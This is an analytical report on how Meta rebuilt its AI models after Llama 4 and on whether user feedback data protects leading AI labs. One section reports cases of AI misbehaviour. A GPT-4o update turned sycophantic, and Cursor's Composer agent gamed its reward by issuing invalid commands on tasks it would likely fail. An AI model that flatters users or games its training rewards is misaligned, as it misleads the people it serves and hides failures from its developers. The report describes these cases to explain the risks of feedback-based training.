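Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, and previewed Behemoth, a model with about 2 trillion parameters. Meta advertised that Maverick ranked second on LMArena, which ranks models by user votes. Meta had earned that rank with an experimental version that was tuned for conversation and that the public could not download. When LMArena tested the public version, it ranked 32nd. Kahn writes that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores.

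Meta denied that it had trained the Llama 4 models on test questions. Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research laboratory, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had fudged the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks. According to LeCun, Zuckerberg then lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun's criticism is informed but not neutral, since he had left Meta by then to start his own company and had not run the Llama 4 project.

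Meta never released Behemoth. In July 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis blamed its failure on a design for handling long texts that hurt the model's reasoning, on weak training data, and on a lack of technical leaders who could choose between competing research ideas. This is another explanation from outsiders who already knew the outcome, but it fits the rest of Meta's record. Meta could run large jobs well and seems to have gone wrong in choosing what to put into them.

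### The new laboratory

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that organises people to write, label and check training data. Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's first chief AI officer. Google and OpenAI, two of Scale's customers, cut back their work with it, which suggests that Meta valued Wang more than it valued Scale's business.

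Zuckerberg named 11 recruits in a memo on June 30, seven of them from OpenAI. The 11 included Trapit Bansal, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, and Jack Rae, who had led pretraining work on Google's Gemini. Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, became the laboratory's chief scientist in July. These recruits had helped other labs build the kind of model that Meta had failed to build.

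Meta reorganised its AI work at least once every few months.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Meta splits its generative AI group into a product team and a team for foundation models |
| June 2025 | It brings its AI teams together in Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Wang |
| August 2025 | It divides the new organisation into four groups: TBD Lab for the largest models, long-term research, products and infrastructure |
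| October 2025 | It cuts about 600 jobs from the other groups and spares TBD Lab |
| March 2026 | It sets up a separate applied AI engineering organisation under Maher Saba |
| May 2026 | It cuts about 8,000 jobs across the company, a tenth of its workforce |

Saba came from Meta's virtual reality division and reports to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, so the applied organisation is separate from Wang's. An internal memo described its job as building a "data engine" to improve Meta's models faster. Kahn notes that many observers thought Zuckerberg was hedging in case Wang's longer-term research did not pay off. But a lab that wants better agents also needs records of real work, and a separate team to collect them makes sense even if the research is going well.

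### Muse Spark

Muse Spark, the new laboratory's first model, came out on April 8, 2026, nine months after Wang's team began work. The lab in the earlier illustration, which starts 20 points behind, also takes nine months from its first hires to a release. Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model and its first major model without downloadable weights.

Meta described the model as "small and fast by design". Its researchers rebuilt the architecture, the training process and the selection of data, and tested the result on a small model before training larger ones. They called this a scaling ladder, in which they confirm the method on each generation before giving the next one more compute. Meta apparently lacked this discipline when it developed Behemoth.

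Muse Spark scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, against 18 for Llama 4 Maverick. On the Epoch Capabilities Index it scored 154, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Meta MuseSpark Earns Independent Epoch AI Validation, Outranking GPT-5.2 on Reasoning*. Maverick had been more than 11 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, which put it at about 133. Meta therefore gained roughly 20 points in a year when the record rose by about 12, or about 1.7 times the frontier's rate of improvement.

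The model's performance was uneven. It beat its main rivals on a difficult test of medical questions and was the second-best vision model Artificial Analysis had measured. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, it scored 42.5 while its rivals scored about 76, according to daily.dev's summary of an article from The Next Web. *Life After Llama*, from DeepLearning.AI, also found that it trailed the best models in coding and agentic work, and Meta acknowledged gaps in both.

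Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, gives more detail on those gaps. On CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can reproduce known software flaws, Muse Spark scored 43.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6. On MLE-bench, which uses past machine-learning competitions, Muse Spark scored 15.8, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.7. Meta's staff read the attempts and suspected that Claude and Gemini sometimes recalled winning solutions. They raised no such suspicion about GPT-5.4, which scored 18.6, so Muse Spark's true gap in machine-learning engineering was probably much smaller than the Claude and Gemini scores suggest.

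### The claim of tenfold efficiency

Meta said its new methods reached the capability of Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute". No outsider has published a measurement of this, but we can check whether it is plausible.

By the MIT researchers' estimate of algorithmic progress, the whole industry would take about 27 months to make a tenfold gain, but Muse Spark came out only 12 months after Maverick. Much of the difference is probably because Llama 4 Maverick was already far behind when it came out. The rest may reflect exceptional advances by Meta's researchers in nine months.

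In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis scored it 35 on its index (*Muse Glimmer*, 2026), compared with 14 for Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters in total. This supports the claim that Meta's methods had improved a great deal. But Alibaba's Qwen3.6, with 27 billion parameters, scored 38 on the same version of the index. By 2026 it was ordinary for a small model to beat Maverick, so Meta's tenfold figure reflects its progress since Llama 4 but is weak evidence of its efficiency relative to other labs.

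Meta's figure also covers only training. A reasoning model uses more computation each time it answers, and this extra computation grows with the number of users.

### Three upgrades in a summer

Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 on July 9, 1.2 on August 5 and 1.3 on September 2. Weiss (2026) reported in Fortune that Zuckerberg promised "aggressive pricing" when 1.1 came out. Meta charged the same low price for all three versions, $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens.

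The table compares Meta's best model with the leader on each version of the Intelligence Index. Scores are comparable only within one version.

| Index version | Date | Meta's model | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | April | Muse Spark, 52 | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57 | 5 |
| 4.1 | July | Muse Spark 1.1, 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 9 |
| 4.1 | early August | Muse Spark 1.2, 54 | Claude Opus 5, 61 | 7 |
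| 4.1.1 | September | Muse Spark 1.3, 62 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 | 4 |
| 4.3 | October | Muse Wonder Full, 56 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 2 |
| 5 | late November | Muse Wonder, 44 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | 21 |

Version 4.1.1 gives the clearest record of the summer because Artificial Analysis scored all three upgrades on it. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 53, 1.2 scored 57 and 1.3 scored 62. Over the same eight weeks the leading score rose from 62 to 66, so Meta's gap to the leader shrank from nine points to four. However, the scores also depend on how the answers are graded. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced this version in August, mainly by changing the AI models that grade the answers, Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, the most of any model, although Meta had not changed it. By comparison, the upgrade from 1.1 to 1.2 added about 4 points.

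Meta improved most in agentic office work, its clearest weakness in April. Artificial Analysis measures this with GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks that uses chess-style ratings. The first Muse Spark was rated 1144 on the version of the test in use that summer. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) puts Spark 1.1 at 1371, Spark 1.2 at 1631 and the leader, Claude Opus 5, at 1852. Spark 1.3 reached 1754 in September. Under the usual chess formula, a model rated d points lower is expected to win 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400)) of comparisons. If Opus 5's rating stayed the same, Meta's expected share of wins against it rose from 2% with the first Spark to 6%, 22% and then 36% with Spark 1.3.

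Coding improved more slowly. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 71.3 on Artificial Analysis' coding index, behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 77.4, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 outperforms GLM-5.2 in coding and costs slightly less*. Wang said in September that Spark 1.3 was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at software development. However, Meta's highest coding scores came from a version it was still holding back for safety testing, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* (2026). The version on sale tied with GPT-5.6 Sol on the overall index. It cost $0.55 per task, against $0.95 for Sol, but that was almost double the cost of Spark 1.1 because the newer models used more tokens.

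In September, Spark 1.3 came fourth, behind two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra, on AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects whose tasks Artificial Analysis keeps private. This result counts against the suspicion, reasonable after the Llama 4 affair, that Meta was again training for the tests.

### Muse Wonder

Meta released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full on October 12. It trained both at Prometheus, its gigawatt-scale data centre, using larger base models than Muse Spark's. Zuckerberg said that Meta had caught up with the frontier, and Wang told Griffin that these were "true frontier models" (*Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*, 2026). Griffin cautioned that developers can game benchmarks.

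Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) addresses the complaint by comparing Muse Wonder Full with Spark 1.3 on tasks that Meta had targeted in post-training and tasks it had not. Its researchers ran both models at several levels of reasoning effort and plotted their scores on the targeted tasks against their scores on the untargeted ones. Both models did better on the untargeted tasks when they reasoned for longer, but Wonder Full did better on them than Spark would have with the same score on the targeted tasks. Meta credits the larger base model. The finding would explain why two models with equal benchmark scores can feel very different in use, though Meta chose both groups of tasks.

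The first outside results were good. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* lists Wonder Full at 56 on the Intelligence Index, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Wonder Full scored 13.1 on a test of legal work, and the closest competitor scored 8.6. It ranked narrowly first on a test of financial research and was three points behind Opus 5.5 on a test of health questions.

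Two weeks later Artificial Analysis moved to version 5, which is harder and mostly private. Scores fell for Meta's models but not for the leaders.

| Model | Version 4.3 | Version 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| Muse Wonder | 52 | 44 | −8 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 48 | 37 | −11 |

Muse Wonder was one point behind GPT-6 Astra on the old version and is 13 behind on version 5. Wonder lost less than Spark 1.3, which is consistent with Meta's finding about larger base models. But both lost a great deal, so some of their earlier scores probably came from familiar kinds of task. Version 5 also includes more difficult coding and command-line work, which had been a weakness of Meta's models since April. The overall scores can't separate these two explanations.

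Artificial Analysis's page on Meta's models, *Meta*, does not list Wonder Full, which Meta sold only through its coding subscription at launch. If Wonder Full kept its four-point lead over Wonder, it would score about 48, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November. Meta had a frontier model by this report's definition for perhaps a month, and by December it was a close follower again.

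Meta is in a stronger position with cheap models. Muse Wonder costs $6.95 per index task. Muse Ember, a smaller model from November, costs $0.14 per task and scores 36, almost as high as Spark 1.3, which costs $2.39. Meta wants to serve billions of people, mostly for free, so a model like Ember may matter more to its business than first place on an index.

### Why Meta recovered

Zuckerberg said success took compute, investment and "very rigorous scientific work", according to The Irish Times' *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta has reached AI ‘frontier’*. That covers nearly everything Meta paid for. Its staff, budget, chips and training method all changed within about a year, so we can't tell from Meta alone how much each contributed. Comparisons with other labs make it slightly easier to estimate their separate effects.

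The switch to reasoning explains part of Meta's gain. DeepSeek gained 6.6 ECI points by turning V3 into the reasoning model R1, and Meta gained about 20 between Llama 4 and Muse Spark. If reasoning added about as much to Meta's score, it accounts for about a third of the improvement, which Meta could have achieved by following a public paper.

More compute can't be the main explanation for Muse Spark. Zuckerberg said in October 2024 that Meta was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 H100s, one of the largest clusters in the world at the time. Muse Spark was deliberately small. At the end of 2025, Meta's laboratory had a little over half of OpenAI's compute, a gap of about four months of growth. Prometheus and the larger base models matter more for Muse Wonder, which Meta trained once it had a method worth scaling.

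The case for crediting the new staff with Meta's recovery rests mostly on timing. Meta hired people who had built reasoning models elsewhere, and nine months later it had a good one. But Google returned to the top in 2025 largely with researchers it already had, and SpaceXAI recovered after its co-founders had left, though it also brought in new people and Cursor's expertise. Expensive recruits are evidently not the only way to recover, but they may have been the fastest way for Meta, whose existing teams had just failed and lost Zuckerberg's trust.

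Few late entrants could match Meta's spending. Meta made about $60 billion in profit in 2025, almost all of it from advertising, and planned capital expenditure of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026. The Scale AI deal alone cost about a hundred times what MiniMax had spent on R&D compute in a year. Meta could also go a year without a competitive model and lose little revenue, because advertisers paid to reach Facebook and Instagram users. A start-up that released a model like Llama 4 might not have been able to try again.

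Other parts of the rebuilding cost much less. Any lab can test a method on a small model before paying to train a large one, let a single group decide what goes into the main training run, and adopt a rival's published method when it appears. Meta had the money to do all of this before April 2025 and did not, which is some evidence that organisation, rather than money, held it back.

### The view from inside the company

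*Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (Ars Technica, 2026), based on interviews with current and former employees and associates of Wang, gives a less flattering picture than Meta's announcements. It describes criticism of Wang's experience, early difficulties with research and internal politics. Wang was 28 when he took the job and had run a data business, not a research laboratory. LeCun also criticised his experience in January. Ars Technica concluded by June that Wang had begun to get results, and the models released since then have strengthened his case. Wang told Griffin in October that people who still doubted that Meta had reached the frontier should try the model.

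The models improved while much of the company was unhappy. Employees told the Financial Times that the job cuts in May had lowered morale. Meta made the cuts under investor pressure to justify its spending on AI, so some staff lost their jobs partly to pay for the laboratory. Large share awards, which usually vest over several years, give people recruited in 2025 a reason to stay for now, but their colleagues elsewhere in Meta lack that incentive. Meta also planned to install software on employees' computers to record their mouse movements and keystrokes as training data for its models.

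## Data and feedback from deployed models

Meta's plan to record its employees' keystrokes would give it data it can't download on how people do office work, including their mistakes and corrections. Labs with popular products can collect similar data from their customers every day. If that data improves the next model, and the better model attracts more customers, a leader could widen its lead over a late entrant that has no customers to learn from.

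### Where training data come from

| Kind of data | Main use | How a late entrant can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Public text, code and images | Pretraining | Crawl the web or use a free archive of it |
| Licensed and purchased data | Pretraining and post-training | Pay publishers, or pay people to write it |
| Practice tasks | Reinforcement learning | Build, buy or generate them |
| Deployment feedback | Post-training | Attract users first |

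Public text gives the leaders little advantage. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, roughly 20 times what DeepSeek used to pretrain the model behind R1. Many websites have since blocked AI crawlers, so a lab that starts now may not be able to collect as much as the early labs did. But it can start from an open-weight model that someone else has pretrained.

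Small labs may not be able to afford data licences. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year to train on Reddit users' posts. That is a small sum for Google but over 40% of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year.

A practice task for reinforcement learning consists of an assignment, the software a model needs to attempt it, and a way to score the result. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such tasks over the following year. Specialist companies sell these tasks, so a late entrant with enough money can buy from the same suppliers.

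A lab usually needs users to get deployment feedback. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* describes the concern that larger models may need more, and more varied, human feedback, which big platforms could keep from their rivals. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, argues that market power increasingly comes from controlling future flows of data and feedback rather than from owning a large stored dataset.

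### From a keystroke to a changed model

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson and Jain, 2025) is an unusually detailed account of how the coding company Cursor learns from its users. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion.

1. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the model predicts what the programmer will do next. It handles over 400 million such requests a day.
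2. If the model shows a suggestion, the programmer accepts or rejects it.
3. Cursor converts the reaction into a reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the model so that actions with high rewards become more likely.
5. Cursor releases the adjusted model to users and collects new reactions. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

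The rewards teach the model when to stay silent. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of +0.15, and one with a 10% chance has −0.15. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and possible edits elsewhere in the code.

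The training algorithm, called a policy gradient method, estimates the direction in which to change the model's parameters θ as the average of

∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a),

where π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, and R is the reward. The estimate is valid only if the current model produced the actions. After each update, the old reactions describe a model that no longer exists, so Cursor has to put the new one in front of users quickly.

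This requirement favours companies with many users. Tab handles about 33 million requests in two hours. A rival with 1% of that traffic would need more than eight days to collect as many. Otherwise it would have to update its model on a hundredth of the data, which would make the random error in each estimate about ten times larger.

Cursor's new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 30. Removing 21 suggestions that users were going to reject would by itself have raised the acceptance rate by 27%, almost the whole reported gain. Users therefore got about the same amount of help with fewer interruptions, which improves the product but is weak evidence that the model became better at programming.

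The method is easy to copy. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* explains how to build an open-source version by modifying Continue, a free coding assistant. The modified software reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A late entrant can set this up quickly but still has to find programmers to use it.

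### Learning from coding agents

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training in rounds of about five hours. Each round starts with billions of tokens from live sessions. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, checks it against a set of tests and releases it.

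Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. With the new training, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest given that Cursor has far more coding sessions than most late entrants could expect to have. They may still accumulate, since Cursor can repeat the process several times a day.

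The larger improvements in Composer came from sources other than user feedback. Cursor credited version 1.5's better reasoning to a more than twentyfold increase in reinforcement learning. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot confirming that Cursor built Composer 2 on Moonshot's open-weight model, Kimi K2.5. Composer 2.5 used the same base, and Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Cursor* that the company attributed the model's gains to larger-scale training, more advanced practice environments and new learning methods. User feedback refined a model whose ability came mostly from Moonshot's base model and training on simulated tasks.

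GitHub Copilot's experience suggests that some editing skills don't need an enormous dataset either. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) lists 65,914 training examples, including some duplicates. About a fifth teach the model to make no edit, which Cursor's Tab model learned from live rejections. GitHub, though, has many users of its own to draw on.

### Flattery, cheating and silence

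Users reward answers they like, even when those answers are not good. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

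User ratings are a useful signal, but they can favor flattery over honesty. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer's reward | Flattering answer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Training favours honesty until the ratings carry 40% of the weight, and flattery beyond that, so a small increase in their weight near that point can abruptly change the model's behaviour.

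The ratings were biased as well as noisy, so more users would not have solved the problem. Averaging over millions of people removes random errors but not a shared preference for agreeable answers. OpenAI also tested the update on a small group of users, who liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the user data looked positive. The company said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

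A model can also learn to exploit the way a company collects feedback. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward, so Cursor began counting those commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, and Cursor had to change the reward again. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose such tricks sooner than simulated tasks do. That is plausible for code that visibly doesn't work, but GPT-4o's users liked the behaviour that OpenAI had to remove.

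For many tasks, the lab never learns the outcome. A user who closes the window may have got a perfect answer or may have given up. A lawyer might find out a year later that a contract was faulty, and the chatbot's developer will probably never hear about it. Cursor, however, can see whether an edit survives in the code, usually within an hour of suggesting it. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for several hours between contacts with the user, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, since the user would judge a finished result. But if an agent takes 500 steps and receives one verdict at the end, the lab can't tell from that verdict which steps helped.

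Privacy terms often keep labs from training on business customers' data. These records are some of the most valuable, because companies are the customers most likely to give an agent long, difficult work. OpenAI does not by default train on data from its business products or API. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers for permission to train on their chats and Claude Code sessions, and said that if they agreed it would keep the data for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change excluded business customers and API users.

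### Training on ordinary conversations

Most users never press a rating button, but their next message often shows whether the last answer helped, as when someone replies "I asked for a table". *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train on such replies without a separate model to grade them. The method splits real conversations into the history, the model's answer and the user's next message. A model that has read the user's complaint can often produce a better answer, so the method trains it to respond to the history alone more like it would after reading the complaint. This improved the model's alignment and instruction following on standard benchmarks without harming its other skills.

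The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats with ChatGPT. A late entrant can download it, so the study is also evidence that a developer with no users of its own can learn something from the users of another company's model.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) uses each person's earlier conversations as well as their replies. The method clearly outperformed strong alternatives when the researchers measured results for individual users. They used a fixed set of conversations but predicted major gains from a loop in which the deployed model keeps learning. Cursor's results suggest such a loop works, but its published gains for Composer were small.

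Recorded sessions can also help a company choose between models. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) builds a simulated user from a programmer's past session and has several coding agents work with it. In a study of 16 programmers, each person predicted how three agents would rank, then compared the agents' work without knowing which agent had produced it. Fourteen changed their ranking, including ten who changed their first choice. Programmers' general opinions of an agent evidently did not predict well how it would do on their own tasks, which is another reason to be cautious about training on ratings.

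### When user data protect a leader

Hagiu and Wright's *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (2020, published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 2023) formally models competition between companies that learn from their customers. An incumbent and an entrant compete in each period for the same customers. The value of a company's product is s + f(N), where s is its value without any customer data, N is the number of periods in which the company has served the customers, and f is its learning curve. Each company can sell below cost to win customers and their data.

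The entrant wins if its product is better by enough in other respects:

s(entrant) − s(incumbent) ≥ A(incumbent) − A(entrant),

where A = (1 − δ) × [f(N) + δf(N + 1) + δ²f(N + 2) + …].

A is the average value of a company's present and future learning if it wins every period from now on. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, gives later periods less weight. The incumbent's current data lead therefore matters less than the difference between the two companies' whole learning paths.

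The table shows an example with δ = 0.9 and learning curves that rise linearly and then flatten. The incumbent has ten periods of data, worth 10 points of quality, and the entrant has no data.

| How the companies learn | How much better the entrant's product must otherwise be |
|---|---|
| Learning stops after 3 periods | 1.9 points |
| Learning stops after 10 periods | 4.1 points |
| Learning stops after 30 periods | 9.3 points |
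| Learning stops after 10 periods, but the entrant gains twice as much from each | can be up to 1.7 points worse |

The incumbent leads by 10 points in every row, but the entrant can easily overcome that lead if learning stops soon. If learning continues for a long time, the incumbent keeps improving while the entrant learns what the incumbent already knows. An entrant that learns more from the same data can overtake the incumbent even if its product is otherwise inferior.

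An entrant can also spend money on data from other sources. If it gets enough to match five periods of use, the threshold in the second row falls from 4.1 points to 1.3. In all these cases, though, an entrant that is behind has to subsidise its customers until its product improves, so it needs investors who are willing to wait.

It also matters whether learning carries across users. When Cursor's Tab model learns from one programmer's rejections, it improves for everyone, whereas a chatbot that remembers one customer's preferences improves only for that customer. Hagiu and Wright find that the entrant faces the same threshold in both cases if it can offer each customer a separate price. But the winner earns less when learning is personal, because customers know that they will be harder to win over later and demand a better deal at the start.

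A company whose product learns both from each customer and across customers can gain a further advantage. Customers want to stay with one product so that it learns their habits, and they want it to be the one everyone else will use so that it improves fastest. If they expect the incumbent to stay ahead, they may choose it even when the entrant is better. However, *Data-enabled learning*, an article by the same economists for the consultancy Oxera, says that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones, such as those of a telephone network.

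The model greatly simplifies the AI industry by assuming that everyone knows how good each product is and that one company gets all the customers in each period. In practice, many businesses use several AI models at once. The model's main lesson probably still holds: a leader's advantage depends on how much there is left to learn from users, not just on how many users it has.

### Evidence from web search

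Search engines are the best place to measure the value of user data, because they have learned from users' clicks for over two decades. Google handles about nine in ten web searches. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) uses internal records from Microsoft's Bing to estimate how much a smaller rival would gain from more data.

Economists followed 43,991 search terms that Bing had not recorded in the previous year. As people searched for a term, Bing learned which results they clicked and sometimes changed the top result. The economists counted only the improvements that came with these changes, because the kind of person who searches for a term can also change over time. They found that the click-through rate, the share of searches in which users clicked the top result, rose with the logarithm of the number of searches, and estimated that each doubling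 of the data adds roughly half a percentage point.

Economists estimate that if Bing had Google's data as well as its own, its click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. In their model of the market, that improvement left Google's share on desktop computers at 88.9%. Their field experiment with 2,354 people suggests that habit and unfamiliarity with Bing, rather than data, keep people on Google. A third of the Google users who accepted $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks chose to keep it afterwards. The economists consider their data analysis more speculative than the rest of their work because it relies on strong assumptions and uses only new search terms.

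Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, found a larger effect for a much smaller company. They worked with the German search engine Cliqz, which kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for 5,000 queries using between 0.1% and 100% of its click data. Human assessors rated a sample of the results without knowing which search engine had produced them.

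In an experiment shortly before it closed, the search engine Cliqz reached its best quality on popular queries with about 20% of its data, and its results were about as good as Google's. Quality was much lower for rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic, and was still rising when Cliqz used all of its data. More than half of all searches were for terms that occurred about once a week in the data, so Cliqz had almost no clicks on them to learn from.

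These results are consistent if returns to data diminish but never reach zero. Cliqz had so little data on rare queries that a modest amount more would have helped noticeably. Bing already had a great deal, so each further doubling would have brought the same small gain but required twice as much new data as the last. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (Liu, McAfee and colleagues, 2017) raises the possibility that scale matters mainly in a range that any viable entrant could easily reach. That looks right for common queries, but Cliqz had not reached that range for most of its traffic. *Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) gives a reason to suspect that such estimates of the returns to data are too low. In Yahoo's data, knowing more about each user made the search engine learn faster across users.

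A lack of user data probably hurts late entrants less in language models than in search. A click on one rare query does little to improve a search engine's results for another, while a model that learns to fix one kind of bug may get better at fixing others. Developers can also start training a model on public text and practice tasks, whereas nobody sells Google's click records. User data could still matter for unusual, specialised work that a newcomer has rarely seen.

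### What a late entrant can use instead

Paying people to judge answers is the oldest substitute for user feedback. In 2022 OpenAI had about 40 contractors write and rank answers. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these answers and rankings to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. However, most of the questions came from OpenAI's customers, so OpenAI still relied on its users for questions.

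Labs can afford expert judgement of short answers, but it becomes expensive for long tasks. Suppose an expert costs $100 an hour. If each judgement takes ten minutes, 100,000 of them cost about $1.7 million. If checking an agent's finished project takes five hours, 100,000 judgements cost $50 million, over a third of MiniMax's yearly spending on R&D compute. Cursor gets its users' reactions to Tab for free, though users are less careful than paid experts.

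Simulated tasks work well when a computer can check the answer, as they did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Jackson and colleagues note that coding is unusually easy to simulate, and that the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate than the computer.

*TellOnce* (2026) measured part of that difficulty by testing whether a simulated user would correct a coding agent when a real person would have, using 790 judgements from five researchers. The simulator caught 95% of the cases in which the person wanted a correction, and 86% of the corrections it made were ones the person wanted. But it identified the preference behind the correction only 67% of the time. An agent trained on such a simulator would often learn that it had made a mistake but infer the wrong preference from the correction.

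Synthetic data, which a model generates, is cheap and plentiful but needs outside checks. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models deteriorate when developers repeatedly train them on the outputs of earlier models. DeepSeek avoided the worst of this by discarding solutions that a program could show to be wrong. No such program exists for a marketing plan or a difficult conversation, so developers need people to judge those. Distillation, or training on a rival's answers, gives a late entrant some of the benefit of the rival's user feedback, but with a delay and legal risks.

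A lab can collect high-quality data from its own staff. If 1,000 engineers each give an agent ten tasks a day, the lab gets over two million records in a working year. That is far less than Tab's traffic, but the lab can see the whole project, learn whether colleagues accepted the code, and ask the engineer what went wrong. It also sets its own privacy rules, although Meta's low morale suggests that staff may not welcome being watched. The main weakness is that the data covers software engineering but not the work of nurses, accountants or shopkeepers.

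A rich late entrant can also buy a company that already has users, as SpaceX did with Cursor. Grok 4.5 improved a great deal afterwards, but it was also a much larger model, so it is unclear how much Cursor's data helped.

### Anthropic's lead with less data

In early 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked five American labs on data and model quality. Google and Meta came first and second on stored data, but not on model quality.

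| Lab | Rank for data | Rank for model quality |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1 | 2 |
| Meta | 2 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1 |

FutureSearch took Anthropic's position as "pretty strong evidence that data matters less than people think". The correlation between the two rankings is slightly negative, at −0.3, but five labs are too few to support a conclusion, and the rankings are one forecaster's opinion.

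The comparison also depends on what counts as data. Google's lead in the ranking comes from Search, YouTube, Gmail and Docs, and Meta's from its social networks. Emails can teach a model how people write, but they don't show whether an agent completed a task correctly. Anthropic had records from Claude Code, which are much more useful for improving a coding agent, though its privacy terms limit which of them it can use. FutureSearch doubted that Anthropic was ahead even on code data.

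OpenAI's recovery in coding is better evidence that a late entrant can compete with fewer users. Its best model nearly matched Anthropic's at fixing real bugs when Codex still had less than half of Claude Code's usage. But OpenAI already had some data on coding requests from ChatGPT's many users, some of whom ask about code.

Meta's history fits the same pattern. It had billions of users both when Llama 4 disappointed and when Muse Spark did well. The new models' weaknesses were in coding and office work, where Meta's social networks gave it little relevant feedback.

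## Customers, revenue and capital

Advertising paid for Meta's new laboratory, but most labs have no such business to fund them. They have to earn or raise the money for their next model, which is much easier for a lab whose current model is good.

### The commercial loop

A good model attracts paying customers, and their payments attract investors. The lab spends the money on compute and staff to build a better model, which attracts more customers. Second Thoughts argues that this loop kept OpenAI and Anthropic ahead for several years, before AI tools were good enough to speed up research much. The loop can also work against a follower, because a weak model brings in little money to improve it.

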